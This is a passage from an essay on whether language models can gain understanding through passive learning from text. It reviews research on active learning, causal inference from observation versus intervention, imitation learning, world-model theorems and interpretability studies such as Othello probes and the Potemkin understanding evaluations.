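To choose well, a learner needs some idea of what might matter. MacDonald and Frank tested this by giving people one block of random antennas and one block of antennas they designed themselves, varying which came first. Those who started with the random antennas improved more and later chose more informative ones. Passive learning had apparently given them a better idea of what to test.

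People can also mistake what is hard to predict for what is informative. In *A preference for the unpredictable over the informative during self-directed learning*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) give the example of a coin that someone believes is fair. The person can't predict the next flip, but would learn little from either result about whether the coin is biased. A learner who always investigates whatever is hardest to predict could keep flipping the coin indefinitely.

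Choosing for oneself can even keep a mistake from being corrected. Outside the laboratory, people often get feedback only on the options they take. Someone who wrongly believes that a group of people is unfriendly may avoid its members and never meet the friendly ones. Liu (2025) calls a related problem the simple-rule trap, in which learners settle on a rule about one feature when the correct rule depends on more than one. They can keep the wrong rule even with many chances to try something else. A passive learner given random examples would at least see some of the cases these learners avoid.

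These failures help explain why Gureckis and Markant (2012), in *Self-Directed Learning*, describe the limits of the advantage as poorly understood. Control over evidence helps learners who ask good questions but can harm those who don't.

### What people know without testing it

Most people have never tested whether the Earth goes round the Sun or whether germs cause disease, and they cannot check their own date of birth from memory. They rely on testimony, which is what others say or write. They can still use this knowledge well, for example by washing their hands before treating a wound.

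Teaching can also limit what learners discover. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) argue that it speeds up learning by narrowing the possibilities children consider. When an adult deliberately showed preschoolers one thing a toy could do, they explored it less and found fewer of its other functions than children who saw the same thing happen apparently by accident. The children who were taught had reasonably assumed that a teacher would show them everything important.

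Colour is a harder test of what testimony can achieve, because people born blind cannot look to check what they are told. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind and sighted participants agreed less about the colours of particular things, but largely agreed about how colour works. For example, both groups expected two natural things of the same kind to share a colour more reliably than two cars. They also made similar predictions about invented objects. The blind participants could therefore apply the concept to new cases, as functional understanding requires, without ever having seen a colour.

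This is strong evidence that a learner can understand something it has never perceived, but weaker evidence for passive learning. Blind people talk to others all their lives and can ask why a stop sign is red or whether a car could be green. They also use touch, sound and movement to learn about the objects that have colours. A language model in pretraining can't ask questions or explore objects in these ways.

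People often don't test an idea even when they can. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, because trying to explain the devices exposed gaps they had not noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for procedures, such as how to bake a cake, perhaps because people can more easily tell whether they know the steps.

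The illusion supports Herd's description of what testing does, since people found the gaps only when they tried to explain. But it makes it less plausible that people usually come to use concepts by testing them. The participants had used zips for years without asking how the teeth lock together. If only tested concepts count as understood, people understand far less than we normally assume. It would also be unfair to compare a language model's everyday answers with those of a person who has just spent ten minutes looking for gaps.

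### Whether other learners need what helps people

Evidence that active learning helps people doesn't show, without further argument, that other learners need it. In most of these experiments, the less active group still learned. For instance, the students who read about circulation twice improved by 22 points, and a few worked out the correct path of the blood. The explainers did better, but that doesn't show that more reading could never have closed the gap.

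Whether these advantages extend to language models also depends on what causes them. If recall helps because people forget, a system that keeps what it has learnt in some other way may not need it. Likewise, an advantage that comes from holding a student's attention may not extend to a machine, whose attention may not wander. The yoked antenna learners suggest another human limit. People learn less from antennas that someone else chose, partly because they can consider only a few ideas at a time. A learner that kept every possible boundary in mind and weighed each example correctly would learn just as much from the same antennas whoever chose them. Language models have limits of their own, including a tendency to overwrite old knowledge, so they may need a similar remedy, but someone would have to show this in the models themselves.

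The advantage of better evidence applies more widely, because it doesn't require a human mind. Even a perfect learner finds the antenna boundary sooner if it can choose its examples. A passive learner can often compensate with more examples, such as 62 random antennas instead of five chosen ones, and language models learn from far more text than any person reads. But more examples don't help if the missing information never appears in them. The kitten in the gondola, for example, could have gone round for another month without learning how its own steps changed what it saw.

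Learning by thinking poses a different problem for a passive learner. Readers can learn Galileo's argument from a book, but someone had to work it out first. A learner that only absorbs the results of other people's thinking may do very well on questions they have already answered, but poorly when the answer follows from what they wrote and nobody has worked it out yet. The human experiments make this a reasonable worry about language models, but they can't show how often language models fail this way.

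## What can be learnt from observation without intervention

More examples don't help a passive learner if every example fits several answers equally well. This is often true of questions about causes, which provide the strongest formal argument that a learner has to act.

### Three explanations for the same observations

Suppose a machine has two lights, X and Y. Each is on half the time, and they are in the same state 80% of the time. In 100 observations, both lights are on about 40 times, both are off about 40 times, and each is on alone about 10 times.

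One explanation is that X causes Y, with X coming on at random and Y copying it 80% of the time. Another is that Y causes X in the same way. A third is that a hidden switch, on half the time, controls both lights, and each copies it about 88.7% of the time. The lights agree when both copy the switch (0.887² ≈ 0.787) or both fail to (0.113² ≈ 0.013), for a total of about 80%. All three explanations predict the same observations, so a million more would only make the 80% estimate more precise.

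An intervention on X can show whether X causes Y. If someone holds X on, X no longer depends on Y or on the hidden switch, so Y will be on 80% of the time if X causes Y and 50% of the time otherwise.

| | X causes Y | Y causes X | Hidden switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights agree when nobody interferes | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Y is on when someone holds X on | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| X is on when someone holds Y on | 50% | 80% | 50% |

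In twenty trials with X held on, Y would be on about 16 times in the first case and about 10 times in each of the others. Holding Y on would then distinguish the remaining two.

According to the causal hierarchy theorem, even perfect knowledge of how often things occur together is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions (Richens and Everitt, 2024, *Robust agents learn causal world models*). Extra assumptions can help. For example, if all effects are linear and every variable has the same amount of random noise, observations alone can reveal which variables cause which.

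*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that causal knowledge doesn't make observation unnecessary either. Someone who knows that light X causes light Y to turn on, but thinks the two agree only 60% of the time, will wrongly predict that holding X on turns Y on 60% of the time.

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) applies the argument to language models. It claims that training on a fixed collection of text captures correlations, whereas intelligence requires predicting the outcomes of one's own actions. But it accepts that a system designed to make such predictions can learn false causes if it only observes.

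### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Choosing what to ask can also help when the examples contain the answer. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one letter at a time, changes state as it goes, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. *DFA learning*, a set of lecture notes from Oxford, gives an automaton that accepts a string of a's and b's if the number of b's leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. It accepts "babb" and rejects "bab", and it needs only four states to track the remainder.

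Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, considered a learner who can ask a teacher whether an unknown automaton accepts a particular string, or propose a complete automaton and ask whether it is right. If the proposal is wrong, the teacher gives a string on which it fails. Angluin showed that this learner can always find the exact automaton, and that the number of questions grows only moderately with the number of states. The four-state example takes at most 48 questions about strings, plus a few for each wrong proposal, by the bound in the Oxford notes.

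Learning from given examples is much harder in the worst case. In 1978, E. Mark Gold proved that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a set of examples is NP-hard, so probably no method is always fast. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant later showed that even predicting an automaton's answers from random examples can be as hard as breaking some widely used codes.

Enough examples determine the automaton, though finding it may take too much computation, whereas no amount of computation can extract the direction of cause from observations of the lights. Known methods find the automaton quickly if the examples include a suitable, fairly small set, so a passive learner can benefit from an author who chose the examples with care.

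Angluin's learner also gets a lot of help. Asking about one string resembles an experiment, but a scientist can't submit a complete theory and get back a counterexample. Angluin showed in other work that neither kind of question alone is enough for fast learning. For example, suppose an automaton accepts only one secret string of 30 letters, each a or b. A learner who could only try strings might need over a billion attempts, while someone who read the string in a manual would know it immediately.

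### Reading about other people's experiments

Text describes what people did and what happened next, whereas the argument about the lights applies to a learner who sees only what happens when nobody interferes. If a manual reports that engineers held X on 100 times and Y came on 79 of those times, a reader can use the results of that intervention to reject two of the three explanations without touching the machine.

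*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that a language model can absorb causal claims without experimenting, because scientific writing is full of them. It cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4, which had also been through post-training, did much better than chance at identifying which of two things causes the other.

Text cannot supply the results of interventions that nobody made or reported. If nobody ever held either light on, any number of observations would leave all three explanations open. The same often applies to particular cases, such as how one patient will react to a new drug or why one company's software keeps crashing. *Online Identification of IT Systems through Active Causal Learning* (2025) compared ways of learning how a computer system responds to changes in its settings. Normal operation covered only a limited range of conditions, and the error of models that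 learnt from it stayed high. When the learner chose interventions across the whole range, its error fell steadily.

A learner may also have the results of interventions and fail to use them. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small models of about 26 million parameters to predict outcomes in invented systems. In each of the 50 test systems, X and Y were negatively correlated even though raising X raised Y. This can happen when doctors give a helpful drug mostly to the sickest patients, so the patients who take it die more often than those who don't.

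Before each question, the models received four records from the system. When all four recorded interventions on X, the model got the direction of the effect right in 41 systems and reversed it in 4. With two intervention records and two ordinary observations, it was right in 18 and reversed it in 19. Doubling the number of intervention records did not solve the problem, but when the observations were removed, the same model was right in seven of the nine systems tested. It could therefore use the interventions, but the observations misled it. These are tiny models that work with numbers, and a large language model might separate the two kinds of evidence better if the text clearly labels them. A version with 0.93 billion parameters still reversed the effect more often with mixed records (about 32%, against 6% with interventions alone), although it often predicted almost no effect.

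### Learning how to experiment by imitation

A reader might learn from a book how to do an experiment they need, even if the book doesn't report that experiment. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether a system could learn to experiment just by imitating recorded experiments. The paper was partly a response to Judea Pearl, who argued in 2018 that a system that only optimises "some property of the observed data" cannot reason about actions and experiments.

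In one thought experiment, a learner studies recordings of an expert who meets a new system of variables each time. The expert first sets each variable in turn and sees what changes. The expert then receives a goal, such as making one variable as large as possible, and uses the results to choose an action. The learner can copy the tests by rote, because the expert does much the same thing every time. Once the learner has run them on a new system, it has all the information it needs about the causes, and it can learn from the recordings how to use that information well. For example, if there are competing explanations of how a machine works, a learner that had copied "hold X on, then hold Y on" from recordings of other machines could use those steps to find out which explanation is right.

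#### The five-variable task

Lampinen and colleagues tested the argument with five variables, called A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. The agent had five steps to experiment, and at each it could set one variable to 4 or −4. It then had to make a given variable as large as possible. The agent used a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, and learnt only to predict what an expert would do. During training, it received no rewards and never tried an action to see what would happen.

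In the training recordings, D never affected E, directly or through other variables, though the two could be correlated because they shared a cause. In the tests, the strongest influence on E came from D or passed through it. The agent therefore had to use its own experiments to discover a link that was absent from every recording.

The agent earned close to the maximum reward. Simple rules can also do well in this task, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's actions with four of them. One rule repeated whichever experiment had given the highest value of the goal variable. Another chose the experiment that had changed the goal variable most, and reversed it if the change was downwards. The other two relied on correlations. The agent's choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of these rules.

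The agent did well only if it could intervene during the test. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the experiments with passive observation, in both training and testing, it did much worse, though still better than with no observations. It also needed varied recordings. The original training data covered 1,277 patterns of causal links. With 428, the agent did less well on new links, and with 195 it did poorly.

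A further experiment tested whether the agent could choose what to investigate. It used ten variables, of which only five were relevant in each episode, and a cue marked those five. The agent learnt to experiment once on each relevant variable and ignore the rest, even for combinations it had never seen in training. Copying a fixed sequence would not have been enough, but the cue identified the relevant variables, which a scientist usually has to work out.

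#### Explanations and a base model

In a harder task, an agent saw objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. It earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in the important feature, but it wasn't told which feature that was. It could first change objects to test each feature. The agent learnt much better when it also had to predict written explanations of the results, such as a statement that shape was the important feature.

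Explanations could even resolve an ambiguity in the examples. In one set of recordings, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. The explanations came from someone who knew the answer and worked much as testimony does for people. Wrong explanations would presumably have misled the agents just as effectively.

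Finally, Lampinen and colleagues gave a written version of this task to Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters that had learnt only by predicting text. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the important feature was always one of the same two, but in the problem the model then had to solve, it was the third. The model could run the tests and then choose the right object when the prompt included explanations and written reasoning, but it could not do this reliably without them.

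The model had to work out less about how to experiment than about what the results meant. The expert in the examples always tested colour, then shape, then texture, so the model could copy the order. When the expert instead stopped testing as soon as it found the answer, the model did much worse if texture was the feature left out. In that case, the expert never tested texture and never had more than one failed experiment. Lampinen and colleagues also picked the best of ten prompts for each condition, though they judged the prompts by performance on the two features in the examples.

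These experiments are good evidence that an agent can learn how to test ideas even if it tests nothing during training. But the agent still had to experiment to learn about each new system, and it failed when it couldn't experiment.

Lampinen and colleagues note that active learning is often more effective or efficient than passive learning in people, animals and artificial agents, and they expect models with some active training to develop more robust causal strategies. Their experiments used systems with only a few variables and an unlimited supply of recordings from a near-perfect expert.

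### Mistaking one's own choices for evidence

Imitation can also fail in a way that more recordings do not fix. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens.

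This is correct as a prediction about the expert. But suppose the model has to choose a box without information about where the prize is. It picks one at random, because the expert opened each box half the time in the recordings. If it treats its own choice like the expert's, it assigns a 100% probability to having found the prize, although the real chance is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. To avoid it, the model has to treat its choice as an intervention, which provides no evidence about where the prize is.

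The mistake can also stop the model from learning from bad results. In another example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the other four each pay out 25% of the time. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

If an observer sees the expert play machine 3, the odds that machine 3 is the best rather than any other given machine rise sixfold (0.6 divided by 0.1). If the machine then pays nothing, the odds fall to a third (0.25 divided by 0.75), so overall they double. That is reasonable when the expert is playing, but a model that treats its own choices as the same kind of evidence becomes more confident in machine 3 even when it plays it and loses. In one run, the model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although machine 1 was the best. When the model learnt only from the payouts, it was mostly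 playing machine 1 by the end of all three runs.

For a language model, the hidden information could be what a writer knew or intended. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps announcing cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it, saying tacos. If the assistant treats its own sentence as written by someone who had seen the menu, it will take that sentence as evidence for cheeseburgers.

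The delusion arises only if the expert knew something the model doesn't. If the model can see into the boxes, it learns the same thing from its own choice as from the expert's. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect little trouble when the model's observations reveal the hidden information.

Otherwise, Ortega and colleagues propose that the model should act during training while an expert says what they would have done in its position. A recording of the expert can't provide this feedback. Once the model departs from what the expert did, the recording no longer shows what would have happened next, and a different recording may come from a case in which the hidden facts were different. They conclude that, without further assumptions, recordings alone are not enough to train a model to imitate such an expert. This is a stronger argument for active learning than its greater efficiency, because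 it applies no matter how many recordings there are.

Lampinen and colleagues' agent succeeded with recordings alone, probably because the expert found out the causes through experiments that the agent could see, so the expert's choices didn't depend on information hidden from the agent. If this explanation is right, text in which people find things out as they go should be better for learning to experiment than text by people who already know the answer.

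Models can be strongly influenced by statements in their own reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about its next move on a grid and added a sentence saying that a different move was correct. The only justification in the sentence was that the model had supposedly looked at the grid again. If the model had been less than 70% likely to make its preferred move, it always switched to the suggested one. Even when it had been at least 95% likely, it switched 62.5% of the time. This supports Ortega and colleagues' account only indirectly, because the researchers wrote the sentence and no hidden expert had chosen the move.

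### What a robust agent has to know

Robust understanding must hold up when circumstances change, and many such changes are interventions. Richens and Everitt proved that any agent that copes with enough of these changes must have learnt an approximate model of the causes involved. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a particular treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the patients' diseases and symptoms.

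The proof shows how to infer an agent's causal knowledge from its choices. Suppose an agent has to guess whether light Y is on. Researchers tell it that they will hold Y off with probability *p*, and otherwise hold X on. If X causes Y, the chance that Y is on is 0.8 × (1 − *p*), so "on" is the better guess until *p* reaches 0.375. If X doesn't affect Y, the chance is 0.5 × (1 − *p*), so "off" is better whenever *p* is above zero. An agent that switches its guess at 0.375 is therefore using the correct probability, 80%, that Y is on when someone holds X on. The researchers can reconstruct the whole causal model by finding many such switching points. If the agent's choices are good but not perfect, they get an approximation.

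The theorem assumes that the agent does well under every combination of a large set of interventions on all the relevant variables, and that it knows which intervention has occurred. It also assumes that the agent's decision can't affect the outcome through the environment. A guess about a light meets this condition, but most actions don't. An agent that does well under fewer interventions may have only part of the causal model.

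Richens and Everitt stress that the theorem applies however the agent was trained, but that no training can produce a causal model if the data don't determine one. An agent that has only watched the two lights therefore can't be robust to interventions on them, except by luck or with extra assumptions, but an agent that has read the engineers' report could be. So the result supports the claim that robust understanding needs causal knowledge, but not the claim that the learner has to do the experiments itself.

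The proof also does not show that the agent represents causes separately inside itself. It uses only what the agent does, so a huge table like Block's would also qualify if it listed the right choice for every intervention.

#### Extensions since 2025

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) later relaxed some of these assumptions in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extending the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot in a factory.

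In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered agents that pursue goals with several steps. Suppose a robot's gripper works on 70% of attempts, and the robot must choose between aiming for at most five successes in its next ten attempts and aiming for more than five. It should choose more than five. If the dividing line is eight instead, it should choose at most eight. The dividing line at which its choice switches shows roughly how reliable it takes the gripper to be.

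The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer goals. Suppose an event has a true probability of 50%, and an agent achieves every goal at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. If the agent can handle goals with 11 steps, the formula guarantees an estimate within about 24 percentage points of the true probability. With 101 steps, this margin falls to about 7.5 points. But an agent that pursues only immediate results may have no such model, even if it pursues them perfectly. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent can see the complete state of a finite environment whose rules don't change, which is far from the situation of a language model talking to a stranger.

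Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average, and allows some randomness in its choices. He also shows that an agent that sees only part of its environment needs a memory that distinguishes the situations its tasks require it to tell apart. The result covers only distinctions that the tasks test, so an agent can do well on one set of tasks without knowing anything about causes that don't affect them.

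Nayebi also shows a limit to what experiments can establish. Suppose half of patients recover with a pill and half recover without it. The pill may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and stop everyone else from recovering. Both possibilities give the same results in any trial, however large. So even someone who knows exactly how often patients recover with and without the pill may be unable to say whether a patient who took it and recovered would have recovered anyway. To answer that, a learner needs further assumptions about how the pill works, whether it ran the trial or read about it.

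## How well models use concepts learnt from text

Text can contain what a learner needs to know about causes, including the results of experiments that the learner could never run. But a network that only predicts text may not learn this in a usable form. It might learn little more than which phrases tend to follow which. Researchers have looked inside networks for knowledge beyond these patterns, and tested whether models that can define a concept can also apply it.

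### Why prediction can reward a compact model

Suppose a collection of text contains ten descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge and ten facts about it. A model that memorised phrases might have to store 100 pairings of a description with a fact. A model that linked each description to one internal representation of the bridge, and that representation to each fact, would need only 20 links. It would also handle new text better, because one more link would connect an eleventh description to all ten facts, while the first model would need ten more pairings.

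Beckmann and Queloz argue that training on prediction can produce something like concepts. Text refers to the same bridge in many ways and many languages, and a model has a limited number of weights. Training strengthens a representation shared across these references whenever it improves a prediction.

But training only rewards distinctions that improve predictions. If the collection mentioned the bridge only in one stock sentence, a model could predict that text perfectly by memorising the sentence. BERT used a similar shortcut when it chose answers partly by looking for words such as "not". Beckmann and Queloz accept that language models store some passages word for word and also rely on shallow patterns. A model can have a good general method for a subject and still use a shortcut on some questions about it.

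### Concepts, facts and principles inside a network

Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding into three tiers and look for a structure inside the network that could support each one. A model with conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. With state-of-the-world understanding, it also represents the current state of things and can track changes. With principled understanding, it has a general rule instead of many separate facts.

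A 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues has been used to illustrate conceptual understanding in language models. The researchers found a pattern of activity for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern appeared when the bridge was mentioned in several languages, described as "the colored bridge in SF", or shown in pictures, and it reached full strength only for that bridge. It also affects what the model writes. When the researchers held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum, the model kept steering conversations back to the bridge and, when asked about its physical form, answered that it was the bridge.

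This result can't show how much Claude 3 Sonnet learnt from predicting text, because the model also learnt from images and was post-trained as an assistant. Researchers also disagree about how reliably sparse autoencoders, the method behind the result, find the patterns that a model uses.

#### The Othello network

The evidence for state-of-the-world understanding comes from a much smaller network trained only on the game of Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show what colour each disc is now, because a disc that Black placed on E5 may since have turned white, and then black again.

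In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network with a vocabulary of 60 moves on lists of moves from Othello games. It learnt only by predicting the next move, without being given the rules or any information about the board. For the main version, a program generated the games by choosing legal moves at random. The network learnt to predict legal moves very reliably, even in games that began with an opening move excluded from its training data. Those games made up about a quarter of all possible games.

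To test whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. Simple probes, which look for a single direction in the activity, made many mistakes. More complex probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, but they might have worked out part of the board state themselves.

Nanda and colleagues removed much of this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). When they used simple probes to test whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white, the probes could now read the whole board almost perfectly. The network had been recording the board from the point of view of whoever was about to play.

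A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. Both teams therefore altered the network's internal activity to represent a board on which a disc had changed colour or disappeared, without changing the list of moves. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. This is strong evidence that it was using its representation of the board to predict moves.

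Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the exercise with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. All seven learnt Othello by predicting moves. At least one, Flan-T5, comes from a family of models that developers had already post-trained on instructions, so not all seven were base models.

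According to Beckmann and Queloz, Nanda and colleagues found that the original network seemed to use its representation of the board less in the final moves of a game. They suspected that a simpler shortcut works well enough once few squares are left.

#### Addition on a circle

Beckmann and Queloz's example of principled understanding is a network that learnt modular addition. It first memorised answers and later replaced them with a general method. The sums wrapped round at 113, so 55 plus 71 made 13, and a complete table of answers would have 12,769 entries.

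The method treats each number as a turn around a circle, with 113 steps in a full turn. For 55, the network turns about 175 degrees, and for 71 about 226 degrees. The total is 401 degrees, or one full turn plus 41 degrees, which is the position of 13. Neighbouring answers such as 12 and 14 lie close to 13 on the circle, so the network repeats the calculation on several circles that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer scores well on all of them.

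The network was a single-layer transformer trained only on sums and their answers, with no text and no reinforcement learning. It found the general method only when the training program also penalised large weights, which discouraged memorising many answers. The method began to form well before the network did well on new sums, because the memorised answers still interfered. A network can therefore score poorly on a test even when a general method is partly in place.

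### Good directions on an impossible map

A model can also score well on a test without having learnt a general method. Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained networks on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan, then asked them for routes between pairs of places that had not occurred together in training. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* reports that the directions were accurate 99% of the time. But when the researchers tried to draw the map implied by the routes, it included roads that don't exist, some of which jumped across Central Park or cut diagonally through the grid.

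A city map works like one of the finite automata that Angluin's learner had to identify, with junctions as states and turns as letters. If two routes end at the same junction, any series of turns possible after one is possible after the other. Vafa and colleagues used this to test whether a network treated two routes to the same junction as leading to the same place. One network, trained on random walks through the streets, scored 100% when they checked only the next turn, but 50% when they checked as many turns ahead as it takes to tell junctions apart.

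The short test is easy to pass because many junctions allow the same next turn. A lost driver can still see that a left turn is possible. They may only discover they are on the wrong street three blocks later, when the road they expected isn't there.

Vafa and colleagues gave similar tests to two versions of the Othello network, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. Only the version trained on random games passed. They then replaced each network's chosen move with a different legal move and let it continue. The version trained on random games still played almost perfectly, but the one trained on championship games immediately went wrong.

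Beckmann and Queloz later drew a more favourable conclusion about the championship version. Its predictions depended on squares all over the board, as an expert's moves do, and they took this as a sign that it understood how the parts of a position fit together. Both findings can be true, because the network may have learnt a good deal about what strong players do in the positions they reach, but too little about the rules to handle other positions. Random games are worse examples of Othello play, but they contain so many unusual positions that the rules are the best way to predict the next move. Lampinen and colleagues' agent needed varied recordings for much the same reason.

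In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learnt the physics behind them. They trained it on simulated orbits, which it predicted well, and then adapted it to related tasks such as working out the force on a planet. The network did not apply Newton's laws and behaved as if it had learnt separate rules of thumb for each task. This result fits the idea that training rewards only distinctions that improve predictions. Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them by gravity, so a learner can predict where a planet will go without a concept of force.

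### From small networks to language models

The Othello, addition, taxi and orbit studies mostly used small networks that learnt from one kind of sequence. These networks resemble base models in having had no post-training, but they were not trained on natural language. The studies show that learning to predict can give a network a usable model of a world, but that accurate predictions don't prove it has one. They don't show how often large language models learn such a model rather than only predicting accurately.

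A large model has some advantages over the taxi and orbit networks. It can read lists of streets, descriptions of neighbourhoods and complaints about one-way systems, which constrain the map in different ways, and it can read Newton's law in a textbook. But its training text is uneven, and on some subjects it may resemble the championship games, with many good examples of the usual cases and few of anything else. It is also harder to check what a model has learnt about a concept such as fairness, because there is no agreed correct answer to compare it with, as there is for each of the 64 squares in Othello.

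Some studies have compared language models with a reference that people built. In *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023) compared models with Wikidata, a large public database of facts. They represented both the models' words and the database's entries as points in space, with related items close together. They learnt a mapping from one space to the other using 16,000 common words, and tested it on 4,000 more. For the largest OPT model, a base model, about 53% of the new words landed among the 50 entries nearest the right one, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Larger models generally matched the database better.

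The figure for that model was only about 20% when the same database was encoded in another way, so the exact degree of similarity means little. I think Christiansen and colleagues go too far when they say that their results settle whether language models form human-like concepts. The results are good evidence that base models learn from text which things are related, but a model could place "haiku" near "sonnet" and still be unable to write either.

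Some evidence suggests that large models also contain general methods like the one for modular addition. Beckmann and Queloz report that models in real use seem to add ordinary numbers using several repeating cycles, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained model, rotates an internal record of its position to work out when a line of text is about to end. However, these are narrow skills, and most tasks people give language models have no such neat procedure.

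### Defining a concept and using it

We can also test whether a model applies the concepts it can define, without looking inside it. We would be surprised if a person correctly explained what a haiku is and then called a limerick a haiku. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) looked for this combination of correct definition and incorrect use in seven models. The title refers to the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

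Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam score is much weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a student if the model makes mistakes that no person would. People's misunderstandings tend to be orderly. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will both define it and write it that way. A few well-chosen questions are therefore enough to reveal such misunderstandings, and Mancoridis and colleagues call a smallest such set of questions a keystone. A person who answers all of them correctly must have understood the concept, because none of the usual human misunderstandings would produce those answers. But a model might misunderstand the concept in some other way and still pass the same exam.

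The test covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model defined every concept, and 94.2% of the 224 definitions were right. When a definition was right, the model also had to classify examples as fitting the concept or not, write a new example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

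The published failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing, but the classifying score is on a different scale. Classifying is a yes-or-no task, so a model that guesses gets about half the answers wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for this task, which gives guessing a score of 1. A score of 0.55 therefore means that models classified 27.5% of examples incorrectly. The other two scores are not doubled, so models failed 40% of the time when they had to write or edit an example.

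| Model | Classifying: wrong | Generating: failed | Editing: failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

These models are the developers' ordinary assistants, not base models, so the study doesn't show what text alone can teach. DeepSeek-R1, which had also learnt to reason through reinforcement learning, classified slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 but did much worse at editing. The study therefore gives no sign that learning by trial and feedback had solved the problem by then.

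Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether models agreed with themselves. Each model wrote either an example of a concept or something that was not an example, then judged in a separate conversation which of the two it was. With the same doubling undone, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 6.5%. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were much more consistent, contradicting themselves 2% and 1.5% of the time, although R1 still failed many of the tasks in the table.

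#### Objections to the study

The most obvious objection is that people can also define things they can't apply. Students often memorise definitions for exams, and the student who could explain how platelets form a scab had a quite different theory of his own. Even someone who understands haiku may write a bad one because they miscount the syllables in "every". Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people. To argue that the tasks aren't too hard, they show selected mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. Some of these mistakes are strange. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then said that the word didn't rhyme. But a few examples can't show how often people would fail the other questions.

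Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a definition alone may be too weak a test, so they also looked at cases where a model had classified some examples correctly. They counted the concept as understood if the model then answered ten more questions, all correctly. Adding examples to the initial test made only a modest difference. This is a fair reply, but the standard is strict, because a model with a 90% chance of getting each question right will get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

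Some tasks also required much more than understanding the concept. A model might have to write an example of a paradox without pronouns, or construct a game in which one player should choose the first action with a given probability. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to generate examples in game theory, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet always succeeded in generating examples of psychological biases. The failures in game theory may have come from difficulty handling numbers as much as from misunderstanding the concepts.

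The labels are also open to question. For the biases, models judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the one most of three psychologists had given. DeepSeek-R1 got 41% of these wrong but only 9% of the game theory examples, where the answer can be calculated. Part of that difference may arise because it is hard to diagnose strangers from a single post.

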